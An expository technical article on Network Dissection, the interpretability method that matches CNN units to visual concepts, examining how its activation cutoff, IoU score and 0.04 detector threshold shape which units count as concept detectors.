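# Scoring metrics and activation thresholds for matching units to visual concepts

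## How a unit is matched to a visual concept

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through layers of many small filters, whose weights come from training. Researchers have repeatedly found single filters that respond strongly to something people have a word for. One filter in a network trained to classify places responds to table lamps, although the training labels named only kinds of places. A filter in an object classifier responds to bicycle wheels. Naming filters this way is part of interpretability research, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes internally.

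A filter produces a grid of numbers for every image, with no natural line between high and low. Before saying that it detects lamps, a researcher must decide which numbers count as high, how to measure the agreement between the high numbers and the pixels that show lamps, and how much agreement is enough. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made these choices in *Network Dissection*, and later papers have both reused and disputed them.

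### Activation maps and pixel labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit broadly, as any function that turns a network's input into a single number. It can be a neuron, a weighted combination of neurons, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits a layer's activity into more readable pieces). In vision work, a unit is usually a convolutional channel, a filter that the network applies at every position of the image to produce a grid of values called an activation map. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each unit in the last convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG-16 has a map of 14 by 14 values. Each of those 196 values depends on a patch of the image called its receptive field.

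The unit's activations are compared with a label mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 at every pixel that belongs to a lamp and a 0 everywhere else.

In the 2015 work that identified the lamp unit, people had no such masks. They looked at the image patches that activated a unit most and wrote a short phrase describing what they saw. That works for a small network, but Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, point out that human inspection does not scale to networks as large as ResNet. Network Dissection replaces human inspection with a calculation. It treats each unit as if it were a segmentation program, which marks all the pixels in a photograph that belong to a concept such as a lamp, and scores how well the unit does this for every concept on a list. The network needs no further training.

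### Broden, the labelled images

The list and the masks come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues built by merging five existing image collections. It has 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. (The published counts per category, from 584 objects down to 11 colours, add up to 1,376. Probably some words serve as labels in more than one category.)

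Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the full image, so the mask for "kitchen" is every pixel of a kitchen photograph. Software added the colour names. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The label set combines synonyms, leaves out 29 overly general words such as "machine" for a car, and includes only labels with at least ten images. The average number of images per label ranges from 38 for scenes and 491 for objects to 59,250 for colours.

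A unit can only match a concept that is labeled in the dataset, Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "the corner of a room", which Broden does not label, so a unit that responded perfectly to room corners would score badly on every labeled concept. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools has a similar problem, because the closest label, "chair", is far too broad.

### From activations to a mask

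Every Broden image is first run through the network, and the activation map of every unit is recorded. Each unit then gets its own threshold T, the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across all positions and images. With 10,000 images and a 14-by-14 map, a unit has 1,960,000 activations, and 9,800 of them exceed T. The share, 0.005, is called the activation cutoff τ, and it was set that small to bring out specific concepts.

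Each unit has its own cutoff, which makes sense because the raw activations of different units are not on a common scale. The unit's cutoff is the same for all images, so a photograph containing nothing that strongly activates the unit may have no active region.

The map is much coarser than the label mask, so the next step is to enlarge it to the mask's resolution. Network Dissection uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in the points between known values with weighted averages of their neighbours. It anchors each known value at the centre of its receptive field. In VGG-16 each value covers roughly 16 by 16 pixels, so the outlines are blurry. Zhou and colleagues add that a unit may not be centred within its receptive field, which can shift the enlarged map by a few pixels. According to its documentation, CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster rewrite of the code, gives slightly different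 results from the original because it enlarges the maps differently.

To make the unit's mask, the method sets each pixel of the enlarged map to 1 if its value is at least T and to 0 otherwise. It aims for 0.5% of pixels to be active, but the share may not be exactly that because T is computed from the small maps and the mask from the enlarged ones.

### Intersection over union

Now there are two masks for each image x: M(x), where the unit is active, and L(x), where the concept is. The score is intersection over union, or IoU:

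IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The bars denote pixel counts, and both sums run over images. The score is the number of pixels that are both active and labelled, divided by the number that are active or labelled.

The intersections and unions are each summed across images before dividing, so images where the concept or the active region is large carry more weight. Suppose one image has 90 pixels in the intersection and 100 in the union, and a second has 0 and 10. Pooling them gives 90/110, or 0.82, whereas averaging the two images' separate scores would give 0.45.

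Suppose a probe set (the labelled images used to compare units with concepts) has 1,000,000 places. A unit is active at 5,000 of them, the 0.5% set by the cutoff. Lamps cover 20,000 places, and the unit is active at 3,000 of these.

| | Labelled "lamp" | Not labelled "lamp" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Inactive | 17,000 | 978,000 | 995,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

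The intersection is 3,000 and the union is 3,000 + 2,000 + 17,000 = 22,000, so IoU is 3,000/22,000, or 0.136. The 978,000 places with neither a lamp nor an activation do not enter the formula.

Oikarinen and colleagues write the same thing with vectors, which makes it easier to swap in other scores later. List the places from first to last. Let a be the vector with a 1 wherever the unit is active, and c the vector with a 1 wherever the label applies. The product a·c counts the places where both are 1, and then

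IoU = a·c / (|a| + |c| − a·c)

where |a| and |c| are the numbers of ones. For the lamp unit this is 3,000 / (5,000 + 20,000 − 3,000). Everything the score depends on is in those three counts.

A score of 0.136 for a lamp detector is ordinary for this method, though it may look low. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show selected units from networks that classify places. A GoogLeNet unit matches "house" with an IoU of 0.137. The highest IoU shown is 0.293, for a ResNet-152 unit that responds to trains, and the two VGG-16 units for "house" reach only 0.070.

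### Which images count

Broden combines different collections, and images from the texture collection have no object labels. If a lamp appeared in one of these images, the unit's activity there would count as a mistake. Network Dissection avoids this by summing, for each concept, only over images that have at least one label of the same category. For "lamp", an object, the sums include every image with any object label, including the many that contain no lamp. Activity in a kitchen without a lamp therefore enlarges the union and correctly lowers the score.

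*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), a study of chest X-rays, instead sums only over images that contain the concept, such as a given pathology. Activity on images without the concept therefore doesn't lower a unit's score. In the lamp example, suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 stray active places were in images with no lamp. Leaving those images out would shrink the union to 20,500 and raise the score to 0.146. The increase is small because lamps cover four times as many places as the unit's active region. With a rarer concept, the stray activity would make up more of the union, and dropping it would raise the score more.

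The cutoff comes from all of Broden, but the category rule limits which images count, so the active share within those images can differ from 0.5%. The running example does not account for this difference.

### From scores to detectors

Each unit has an IoU with every concept and may score fairly well on several, such as "lamp" and a material common in lampshades. Network Dissection keeps only the concept with the highest score. If that score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept; otherwise it gets no label. Critics have complained that Network Dissection gives no reason for setting this acceptance threshold at 0.04.

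Bau and colleagues describe a whole layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches. A layer in which three units match "lamp", one matches "dog" and one matches "grass" has five detectors but three unique detectors. The count measures variety, so another lamp unit would not raise it. Zhou and colleagues concede that this measure might favour large networks.

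One of the first uses of the count of unique detectors was to test whether naming single units makes sense. An earlier paper had claimed that random mixtures of units are just as interpretable as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier, and rotated them at random, so each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. This shows that the procedure detects a property of individual units, whatever the right cutoff and threshold are.

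In another check of the labels, raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only units that people had already been able to describe validly. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of the phrases written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The Network Dissection paper attributes the first-layer gap to Broden having too few words for the simple colours and textures that early layers respond to.

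### What a match leaves open

Matching a unit to a concept describes what the unit responds to, but not what the network does with the response. Oikarinen and colleagues call such labels input-based explanations because they approximate the function from an input to the unit's activation and leave out everything downstream of the unit. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the objection that a good match does not show whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept.

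Testing whether a network relies on a unit takes a different experiment from matching the unit to a concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, forced chosen units of VGG-16 to output zero and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes. Removing the four units that mattered most reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top twenty reduced it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all scene classes hardly changed. The matching procedure had already labeled the four units snow, mountains, houses and trees, so in this network the labels fit the units' role rather well. Units that were important to many classes also tended to have higher IoU.

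The same paper also applies the matching procedure to an image generator, a network that produces pictures of kitchens from random numbers, and scores its units against the finished pictures. Unit 381 is active where lampshades appear. The IoU formula is the same in both settings, but this unit cannot be described as detecting lampshades, because it activates before there is an image to detect them in. It is part of the computation that produces them.

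### The choices

Even with the images and labels fixed, whether a unit counts as a lamp detector depends on the activation cutoff, the score and the acceptance threshold. Network Dissection counts the top 0.5% of a unit's activations as active, scores the match by IoU, and requires an IoU above 0.04. Other settings are in use, sometimes by the same researchers. The 2020 study counts the top 1% of activations as active and keeps the 0.04 threshold. It also uses a segmentation network instead of human annotators to label 1,825 concepts, and that network is far from perfect, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects.

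Such decisions can change whether a unit counts as a detector. In that study, unit 150 of VGG-16 matches "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09, which makes it a detector at an IoU threshold of 0.04 but not at 0.10. Bau and colleagues also took the unit's highest activation anywhere in an image and classified the image as an airplane picture if that value exceeded 23.4. On photographs from a different dataset, this rule separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

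## The activation cutoff

Network Dissection applies the activation cutoff τ by setting a level T for each unit such that, over all the unit's activations a in the probe set,

P(a > T) = τ = 0.005.

A unit that responds strongly to one rare thing and a unit that is mildly active everywhere therefore both have 0.5% of their positions active. The definition fails only for units that are rarely active. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so no level satisfies the equation if a unit is above zero at fewer than 0.5% of positions.

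The share is a fraction of positions, not images. In the earlier example of 10,000 images with 14-by-14 maps, the 9,800 active positions could fill the maps of 50 images or be spread across 9,800 images, one in each.

Most later work kept 0.005. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) used it explicitly to match Network Dissection, but applied the cutoff before enlarging the maps. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) used the same value but proposed a different score.

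### Tighter and looser cutoffs

Zhou and colleagues say they chose a tight cutoff to reveal which fine-grained concepts a unit is selective for. They also varied τ from 0.0025 to 0.04 on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify places. The method identified fewer objects when τ was below 0.005, and it labelled more units with generic concepts such as colours, textures and large regions when τ was above 0.005.

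Zhou and colleagues also followed two units through the sweep. At tight cutoffs one matched paintings and the other matched horses, but at loose cutoffs the best match for both was the colour brown. They conclude that both units are generally sensitive to brown and that their differences appear only at tight cutoffs.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found a similar result over a wider range of cutoffs in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They took 100 random units and loosened the cutoff in steps from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. They labelled the units with the method from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which matches a unit to a logical formula such as "cat OR dog" instead of a single concept. As the cutoff loosened, colours made up a larger share of the labels and objects a smaller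 one.

So the label depends on the cutoff, but what the painting and horse units respond to at lower activations may not explain why their labels changed to "brown". Some of the change comes from how IoU is calculated, and would happen even if the units' preferences were the same at every activation level.

### A ceiling on IoU

Suppose a unit is active at a share τ of places and a concept covers a share p. The intersection can be no larger than the smaller of the two regions, and the union can be no smaller than the larger one. This gives

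IoU ≤ min(τ, p) / max(τ, p).

The lamp unit is active at 5,000 places out of 1,000,000, and lamps cover 20,000. Even if every active place showed a lamp, the unit's IoU would be only 5,000/20,000, or 0.25, which is the maximum. Its actual score of 0.136 is more than half of that.

The ceiling is 1 only when the active region and the concept are the same size. The next table shows how the ceiling varies across three concepts, using sizes invented for illustration.

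| Cutoff τ | Horse (0.1% of places) | Lamp (2%) | Brown (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Raising τ from 0.005 to 0.04 lowers the ceiling for horses by a factor of eight and raises the ceiling for brown by the same factor, which is enough to change a unit's label. For example, a unit might have 5,000 active places at τ = 0.005, covering 800 of the 1,000 horse places, with half of the active places brown. It scores 800/5,200, or 0.154, for "horse" and 2,500/102,500, or 0.024, for "brown". At τ = 0.04, the unit has 40,000 active places, which include all the horse places, and half of them are still brown. Its score falls to 1,000/40,000, or 0.025, for "horse" and rises to 20,000/120,000, or 0.167, for "brown". The unit's label changes from "horse"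 to "brown", although it covers more of the horse places than before and the proportion of brown in its active region is the same.

The same arithmetic may explain why the tighter setting found fewer objects. If 60% of the lamp unit's active places still showed lamps at τ = 0.0025, its IoU would fall from 0.136 to 1,500/21,000, or 0.071. A score of 0.06 for a concept of that size would fall to about 0.03, below Network Dissection's 0.04 threshold for a detector.

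Loose cutoffs also raise the score that a unit can get by luck. If the active places fell at random, the expected intersection would be τp, and IoU would come to roughly

τp / (τ + p − τp).

A random mask's score is never larger than τ, so at the usual cutoff it is at most about 0.005 for any concept. At τ = 0.2, a random mask scores about 0.11 for a colour that covers 20% of places, which is close to the lamp unit's real score. This is a good argument for a tight cutoff, separate from the argument about specific selectivity.

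Both formulas need the active share on the images that enter the score, which for "lamp" are only those with object labels. Suppose Broden had 2,000,000 places and the unit was active at 10,000 of them, or 0.5%. If the images with object labels contained 1,000,000 of those places and 8,000 of the active ones, the active share there would be 0.8%, and the ceiling for lamps would be 0.40 instead of 0.25. The two shares should be closer in the 2020 study of VGG-16, where Bau and colleagues set the level on the enlarged maps and used a segmentation network to label every image.

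### Whether size explains the shift

La Rosa and colleagues argue that units recognise different concepts at different levels of activation, and they reject the idea that larger masks alone produce the shift towards colours. Only one of their three reasons seems convincing.

First, they say that a larger mask also overlaps more with small concepts, whose IoU should approach 1 faster than that of large concepts, so the mix of labels should stay about the same. But a larger mask also increases the union. For a concept that covers 1% of places, the highest possible IoU rises only until 1% of places are active, then falls to 0.05 when the top 20% are active.

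They also observe that colours and objects have similar average areas, but that changing the cutoff affects them in opposite ways. However, the ceiling depends on how much of the whole probe set a concept covers, and in Broden a colour appears in 59,250 images on average, compared with 491 for an object. If the areas they compared are areas within single images, as seems likely, colours still cover much more of the data.

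Their remaining evidence is harder to dismiss. They applied the same procedure to a unit's lowest activations above zero and compared bands of equal size at the two ends of the range. Equal bands have equal ceilings, yet the mix of label categories was different. Size can't account for that difference, and the obvious explanation is that the unit responds to different things at the two ends of its range.

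Both effects probably contribute. The painting and horse units may well respond to brown at lower activations, but their change of label is weak evidence of this, because the arithmetic also favors that change.

### Fitting the cutoff to the concept

One way to escape the ceiling is to let the size of the active region depend on the concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, did this for image generators. Each pair of unit and concept had its own cutoff, the one that maximised a quantity called the information quality ratio:

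I / H.

I is the mutual information between the unit's mask and the concept's mask, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. H is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the pair. The ratio I/H is 0 if the masks are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

For the lamp unit at τ = 0.005, I is about 0.012 bits and H about 0.174 bits, so the ratio is 0.07. Suppose that at τ = 0.02 the unit is active at 20,000 places and 9,000 of them show lamps. The ratio rises to 0.14, so this criterion would select the looser cutoff. IoU also rises, from 0.136 to 0.29. A smaller share of the active places show lamps (45% instead of 60%), but the active region is now about the same size as the lamp region.

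One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and another in a generator of living rooms matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. These scores are not comparable with those from a fixed cutoff, which might have limited the same units to a much lower maximum IoU.

Choosing a separate cutoff for each concept makes the cutoff depend on the labels it is supposed to help evaluate. This can make a unit look better than it is, so the study chose the cutoffs on a separate validation set. A unit also no longer has a single active region, because its masks for "sofa" and "ceiling" come from different cutoffs. The winning label may therefore describe activations that would not normally be considered high.

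Something like this happened with one unit in the living-room generator. People who looked at the 20 images that activated it most called it a sofa unit, while the automatic method labelled it "ceiling" because it counted many ceiling activations in a sample of 1,000 images. The automatic label may still be right, since the people saw only the strongest activations. Such conflicts were uncommon, and raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels that the method assigned with confidence in that layer.

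The 2020 study went back to one cutoff per unit, the top 1% of its activations. Compared with the original 0.5%, this doubles the highest possible IoU for concepts that cover more than 1% of locations and halves it for concepts that cover less than 0.5%. An IoU of 0.04 is therefore not quite comparable between the two papers.

Researchers can also set the cutoff using activations from a single image. Zhou and colleagues highlighted the top 0.2 of a unit's activations in an image to illustrate why a classifier made a prediction. This shows where the unit responded most, but it highlights a region in every image, even one in which the unit barely responds. It would be a poor choice for scoring, because the lamp unit would appear to find lamps in photographs of beaches.

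A researcher could also tune the share, τ, on units whose concepts are already known, choosing the value at which the score most often identifies the known concept, and then apply that value to other units. The result would still depend on how closely the known units resembled the unknown ones.

Every score that compares two masks needs a cutoff to decide which activations count as on. Oikarinen and colleagues write this cutoff as a function that sets the top fraction α of activations to one and the rest to zero. IoU uses only these binary values, while correlation uses the original activations and needs no cutoff.

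### Several ranges for one unit

La Rosa and colleagues instead give a unit several labels. They sort its non-zero activations into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar values together. Each group defines a range, and a place counts as active for that range if its value falls within it. For each range, the method then searches formulas of up to three concepts for the one with the highest IoU.

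They preferred k-means to equal percentiles because a fixed split can divide the activations for one concept. If half of a unit's responses to cars fall in one range and half in the next, neither range overlaps much with "car", and the method may miss the concept.

The main experiment used the last layer of a ResNet-18 classifier trained on places. Range 1 has the lowest activations and range 5 the highest.

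| Range | Average IoU | Share of units with a default label | Predictions that changed when the range was masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

IoU is highest for the lowest activations, but the labels there are mostly combinations like "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range got labels of this kind. They call these default labels, meaning the labels the search returns when activations are random. The chance formula predicts this, since a large region placed without regard to content matches large concepts best. An IoU of 0.27 in range 1 is therefore much less impressive than 0.09 in range 5.

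In a layer whose activations can be negative, the default labels appear mostly in the middle of the activation range. In DenseNet-161, 95% of units had one in range 3, where the values lie near zero, and only 5% had one in range 1 or range 5. Default labels seem to depend on an activation's distance from zero rather than its rank. A cutoff that takes only the highest activations would miss anything specific at the negative end.

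Ranges 3 and 4 of ResNet-18 are the most interesting, because they lie below the highest range and almost never have default labels. La Rosa and colleagues checked the labels by hiding everything in an image except the labelled concept and comparing the unit's activations before and after. The average similarity was 0.62 for range 3 and 0.53 for range 4, compared with 0.58 for range 5, the highest. By this test, the labels for ranges 3 and 4 are about as good as those for range 5.

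The concepts that a unit responds to in different activation ranges are often related. Unit 455 responds to streets in every range, and the settings become more specific as the activation rises. In many units, the areas of lower activation also surround the object that the higher activations cover. Other units respond to unrelated concepts in different ranges. For example, the labels for unit 368 include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park.

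La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% had unrelated concepts somewhere across their five activation ranges. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they considered only the highest activations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because five formulas offer more chances for a mismatch than one, and La Rosa and colleagues say that the judgement is subjective. About 15% of units had related labels in all five ranges, and for those a tight cutoff probably gives a fair impression of the whole unit.

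### How much the highest activations matter

Even if lower activations have a meaning, the network might make little use of them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50, which classifies ImageNet photographs. They set one unit at a time to zero and ran the network on the validation images. They measured a unit's impact on an image as the average of the resulting changes in accuracy and loss (a measure of how badly the network predicts the correct class), each as a fraction of the network's total.

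They then ranked the images by the unit's mean activation and calculated what share of its total impact, ignoring signs, came from the top-ranked images. If all images contributed equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact.

| Images with the highest activation | First convolution | Layer 4 (the last block) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
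| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Several labelling methods use only images in the first two rows. Oikarinen and Weng argue that Network Dissection has a similar problem, because it is designed to explain only the top 0.5% of activations.

Their remark that impact is spread "quite evenly" over inputs is stronger than the numbers support. In layer 4, an image in the top 0.2% matters about ten times as much as an average image, though these images account for little of the total impact because there are so few of them. In the first convolution, the spread is close to even.

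The design may also exaggerate the contribution of ordinary images. It ignores the sign of each change, so small changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Setting a unit to zero also removes its usual level of activity, which later layers may depend on. The experiment also did not measure the range that Network Dissection uses. It ranked whole images, while Network Dissection selects positions within images, and 0.5% of positions can be spread over far more than 0.5% of images.

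The masking test by La Rosa and colleagues is more relevant. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions. Masking all of range 5 changed 13.8%, and masking any one of the lower ranges changed between 9.7% and 12.9%. The top 0.5% has a large effect for its size, but the network also uses the other activations, including the middle ranges that Network Dissection never labels.

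Oikarinen and Weng also tested how well different explanations predict a unit's activation on new images. For the last block of ResNet-50, the average correlation with the real activations was 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels and 0.29 for their own method, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of labelled concepts. Their method's higher score is expected, because it can use up to ten concepts and was trained to predict the full range of activations. Network Dissection's low score is more informative, because it shows that a label for a unit's highest activations predicts little about its behaviour in general.

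The tight cutoff is still defensible for finding what a unit responds to most selectively. The top 0.5% of activations is a sensible place to look, and it keeps chance matches rare. But using a label found there to describe the whole unit is misleading. La Rosa and colleagues point out that comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way, since a layer that looks uninterpretable at its highest activations may have clear concepts at lower ones.

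Reporting the best label at several cutoffs, as Zhou and colleagues did for the painting and horse units, would help if readers compare each score with its ceiling. A change from "horse" to "brown" may mostly reflect the change in ceilings, but a change between two small concepts of similar size is harder to explain that way. Neuron 136 in layer 4 of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A tight cutoff would correctly identify snow, but removing the unit might also affect how the network processes dogs.

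## The acceptance threshold and the number of detectors

Network Dissection counts a unit as a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04, so a unit at 0.041 is a detector and a unit at 0.039 gets no label, even though their scores are nearly equal. Someone studying a single unit can ignore the threshold and look at the score. The threshold matters more to someone comparing networks by their number of detectors.

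Bau and colleagues draw many of their conclusions from counts of detectors. They find more unique detectors in networks trained on places than in networks trained on ImageNet's object photographs. Networks trained without human labels have many texture detectors but few object detectors, and batch normalization, a training technique that rescales activations, seems to reduce the number of detectors. All of these counts use an IoU threshold of 0.04, which they do not derive from anything.

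### Would another threshold give the same ranking?

Bau and colleagues defend their threshold in one sentence, writing that a different threshold would change the number of detectors in every network but that "relative orderings remain stable". Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in the longer version of the paper. Neither version reports detector counts at a second threshold.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that the threshold is "surprisingly low" and unexplained. Whether it is low depends on what a score of 0.04 means, which takes some arithmetic. The missing explanation would matter less if the rankings really were stable, but nothing in the method guarantees that. Here is an invented example with two networks:

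| | Units at IoU 0.05 | Units at IoU 0.15 | Detectors at threshold 0.04 | Detectors at threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Network B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 30 |

Network A has many weak matches and network B has fewer but better ones, so A has more detectors at a threshold of 0.04 and fewer at 0.10. The ranking doesn't depend on the threshold only if one network has more units above every reasonable threshold. Checking this takes little extra work because the scores are computed before the threshold is applied. The stability that Bau and colleagues report therefore applies to the networks they compared and may not hold for others.

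### Counts with and without the threshold

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) provide a limited test of the claim in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. They ran Network Dissection on two public copies of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, one from the software library TorchVision and the other from Network Dissection's own collection of models. They counted the unique concepts in two layers, first keeping every unit's best match and then keeping only matches above 0.04.

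| Layer | Copy of VGG-16 | Unique concepts, no threshold | Unique concepts, IoU above 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv4_3 (earlier) | TorchVision | 114 | 51 |
| Conv4_3 (earlier) | Network Dissection | 118 | 47 |
| Conv5_3 (last) | TorchVision | 144 | 96 |
| Conv5_3 (last) | Network Dissection | 144 | 102 |

In the earlier layer, the threshold reverses the ranking of the two networks. The TorchVision copy is four concepts behind without it and four ahead with it. This is weak evidence against Bau and colleagues, since two networks with the same design and training data are nearly tied anyway. The difference between the two layers is larger, and the last layer has more unique concepts with or without the threshold.

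The threshold has a bigger effect on which kinds of concept appear. In the earlier layer of the TorchVision copy, the units match 35 objects, 34 object parts and 31 textures without the threshold, but only 10 objects, 15 parts and 22 textures with it. The layer seems to respond about equally to objects and textures until weak matches are removed, and then textures are the most common. The other copy shows the same pattern.

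The threshold also affects the well-known finding that object detectors become more common in later layers. Between the two layers of the TorchVision copy, the number of matched objects rises from 35 to 47 without the threshold and from 10 to 31 with it. The finding holds in both cases, but the rise is much steeper with the threshold. The steeper rise is probably more accurate, because without a threshold every unit gets a label, even one whose best score is barely above chance.

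Chormai and colleagues did not apply the threshold in their main experiments, where they wanted to assign a concept to every unit. Their formula, as written, sums only over images that contain the concept, which makes the 0.04 threshold easier to reach than with the 2017 formula.

The chest X-ray study, *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, sums in the same way and also keeps the threshold at 0.04. It acknowledges that the threshold affects the number of detectors, but argues that only comparisons between models are of interest. In one comparison, the version of a classifier trained with extra weight on rare diseases had 100 detector units, compared with 65 for the ordinary version, although its diagnoses were no more accurate.

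A gap of 35 units is large, and layer size cannot explain it because the two versions have the same architecture. But a count at a single threshold doesn't show how much the units improved. If the extra weighting moved 35 units from an IoU of 0.03 to 0.05, the count would rise by 35 even though those units matched their concepts only slightly better. A second count at a threshold such as 0.08 would help distinguish this from a gain of 35 strong detectors.

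### What a score of 0.04 requires

An IoU of 0.04 sounds like a 4% match, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reads it roughly that way when it speaks of a unit highlighting the same regions in 4% of cases. But IoU is not a share of cases. If A places are active, C places have the concept and x places have both, the IoU is x / (A + C − x), and setting this to 0.04 gives

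x = 0.04 (A + C) / 1.04 = (A + C) / 26.

To pass, the overlap must exceed 1/26 of the sum of the two areas. The next table gives the required overlap for a unit that is active at 5,000 of 1,000,000 places, as in the lamp example. The last column compares it with the overlap expected if the active places fell at random.

| Concept covers | Overlap needed | As a share of the active places | As a share of the concept | Compared with chance |
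|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 200 | 4% | 100% | 200 times |
| 0.1% | 231 | 4.6% | 23% | 46 times |
| 0.5% | 385 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 15 times |
| 2% | 962 | 19% | 4.8% | 10 times |
| 10% | 4,038 | 81% | 4.0% | 8 times |
| 12.5% | 5,000 | 100% | 4.0% | 8 times |

So the same threshold requires a larger share of a unit's active places to match when the concept is larger. If a concept covers 0.5% of places, a unit can count as its detector even when more than nine in ten of the unit's active places show something else. For a colour that covers 10% of places, about four in five active places must have that colour. The lamp unit's overlap of 3,000 is about three times what the threshold requires.

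An acceptance threshold of 0.04 is too low if "detector" means that the unit responds mostly to the concept, at least for small concepts. Bau and colleagues show that even among GoogLeNet's best matches, one unit activates on both horses and dogs, and another on both jets and white ellipsoids. But 0.04 is fairly strict as a test of whether the overlap is more than accidental, since it requires at least eight times the overlap expected by chance.

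A unit that reaches an IoU of about 0.30 matches its concept closely, although the critic also complains that even the best example units score no higher. Because of the ceiling on IoU, a unit active at 0.5% of places can reach 0.30 only for concepts that cover between 0.15% and 1.7% of places.

### Concepts that cannot pass

The first and last rows of the table are the limits of what Network Dissection can detect. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the scored places, or more than 12.5%, cannot reach 0.04 even if the overlap is as large as it could possibly be. In general, with a cutoff τ and an acceptance threshold t, the concept's share p has to satisfy

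tτ < p < τ/t.

Raising t to 0.10 narrows the range to between 0.05% and 5%. Doubling τ to 0.01 instead, as in the 2020 study of VGG-16, moves the range to between 0.04% and 25%. These figures assume that the unit's active share on the scored images equals τ, which is only roughly true when the method leaves out some images.

Colours are the concepts most likely to cover too many pixels to pass the threshold. Every pixel in Broden is labelled with one of eleven colours, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, and the most common ones probably cover more than 12.5%. If so, no unit could count as a detector for them at the standard settings, however strongly it responded to them. In each of the four VGG-16 layers above, only one colour passes the threshold.

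Other concepts are too small to reach the minimum. Broden accepts a label with as few as ten images. An object that appears in ten images and fills 5% of each would cover the equivalent of half an image. Broden has about 17,800 images with scene labels, estimated from its 468 scenes and their average of 38 images each. These images come from a collection that also supplies object labels, so the object would cover at most about 0.003% of the scored places, roughly a seventh of the minimum.

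The number of unique detectors therefore can't come close to 1,197, even in a network with a perfect unit for every concept. This weakens another complaint from the same critic, that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit in ResNet, because some of the other concepts probably could never have been matched.

Scenes are within the range, but the standard is odd for them because a scene label fills the whole picture. An average scene covers 1 in 468 (0.21%) of the scene-labelled images. To pass as a "kitchen" detector, a unit would have to be active over about 13% of the total area of the kitchen photographs. A unit that found the stove in every kitchen might fail, because stoves are small. This may partly explain why the threshold removes so many scenes in the last layer of VGG-16. In the TorchVision copy, scenes drop from 31 to 11, while textures drop only from 29 to 24. A texture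 usually continues across the picture, so a unit that responds to it has a better chance of covering enough of the area.

### Matches by luck

A random mask scores far below 0.04 on average at the usual cutoff, but not at a loose one. With 20% of places active, nearly every unit would count as a detector for some common colour.

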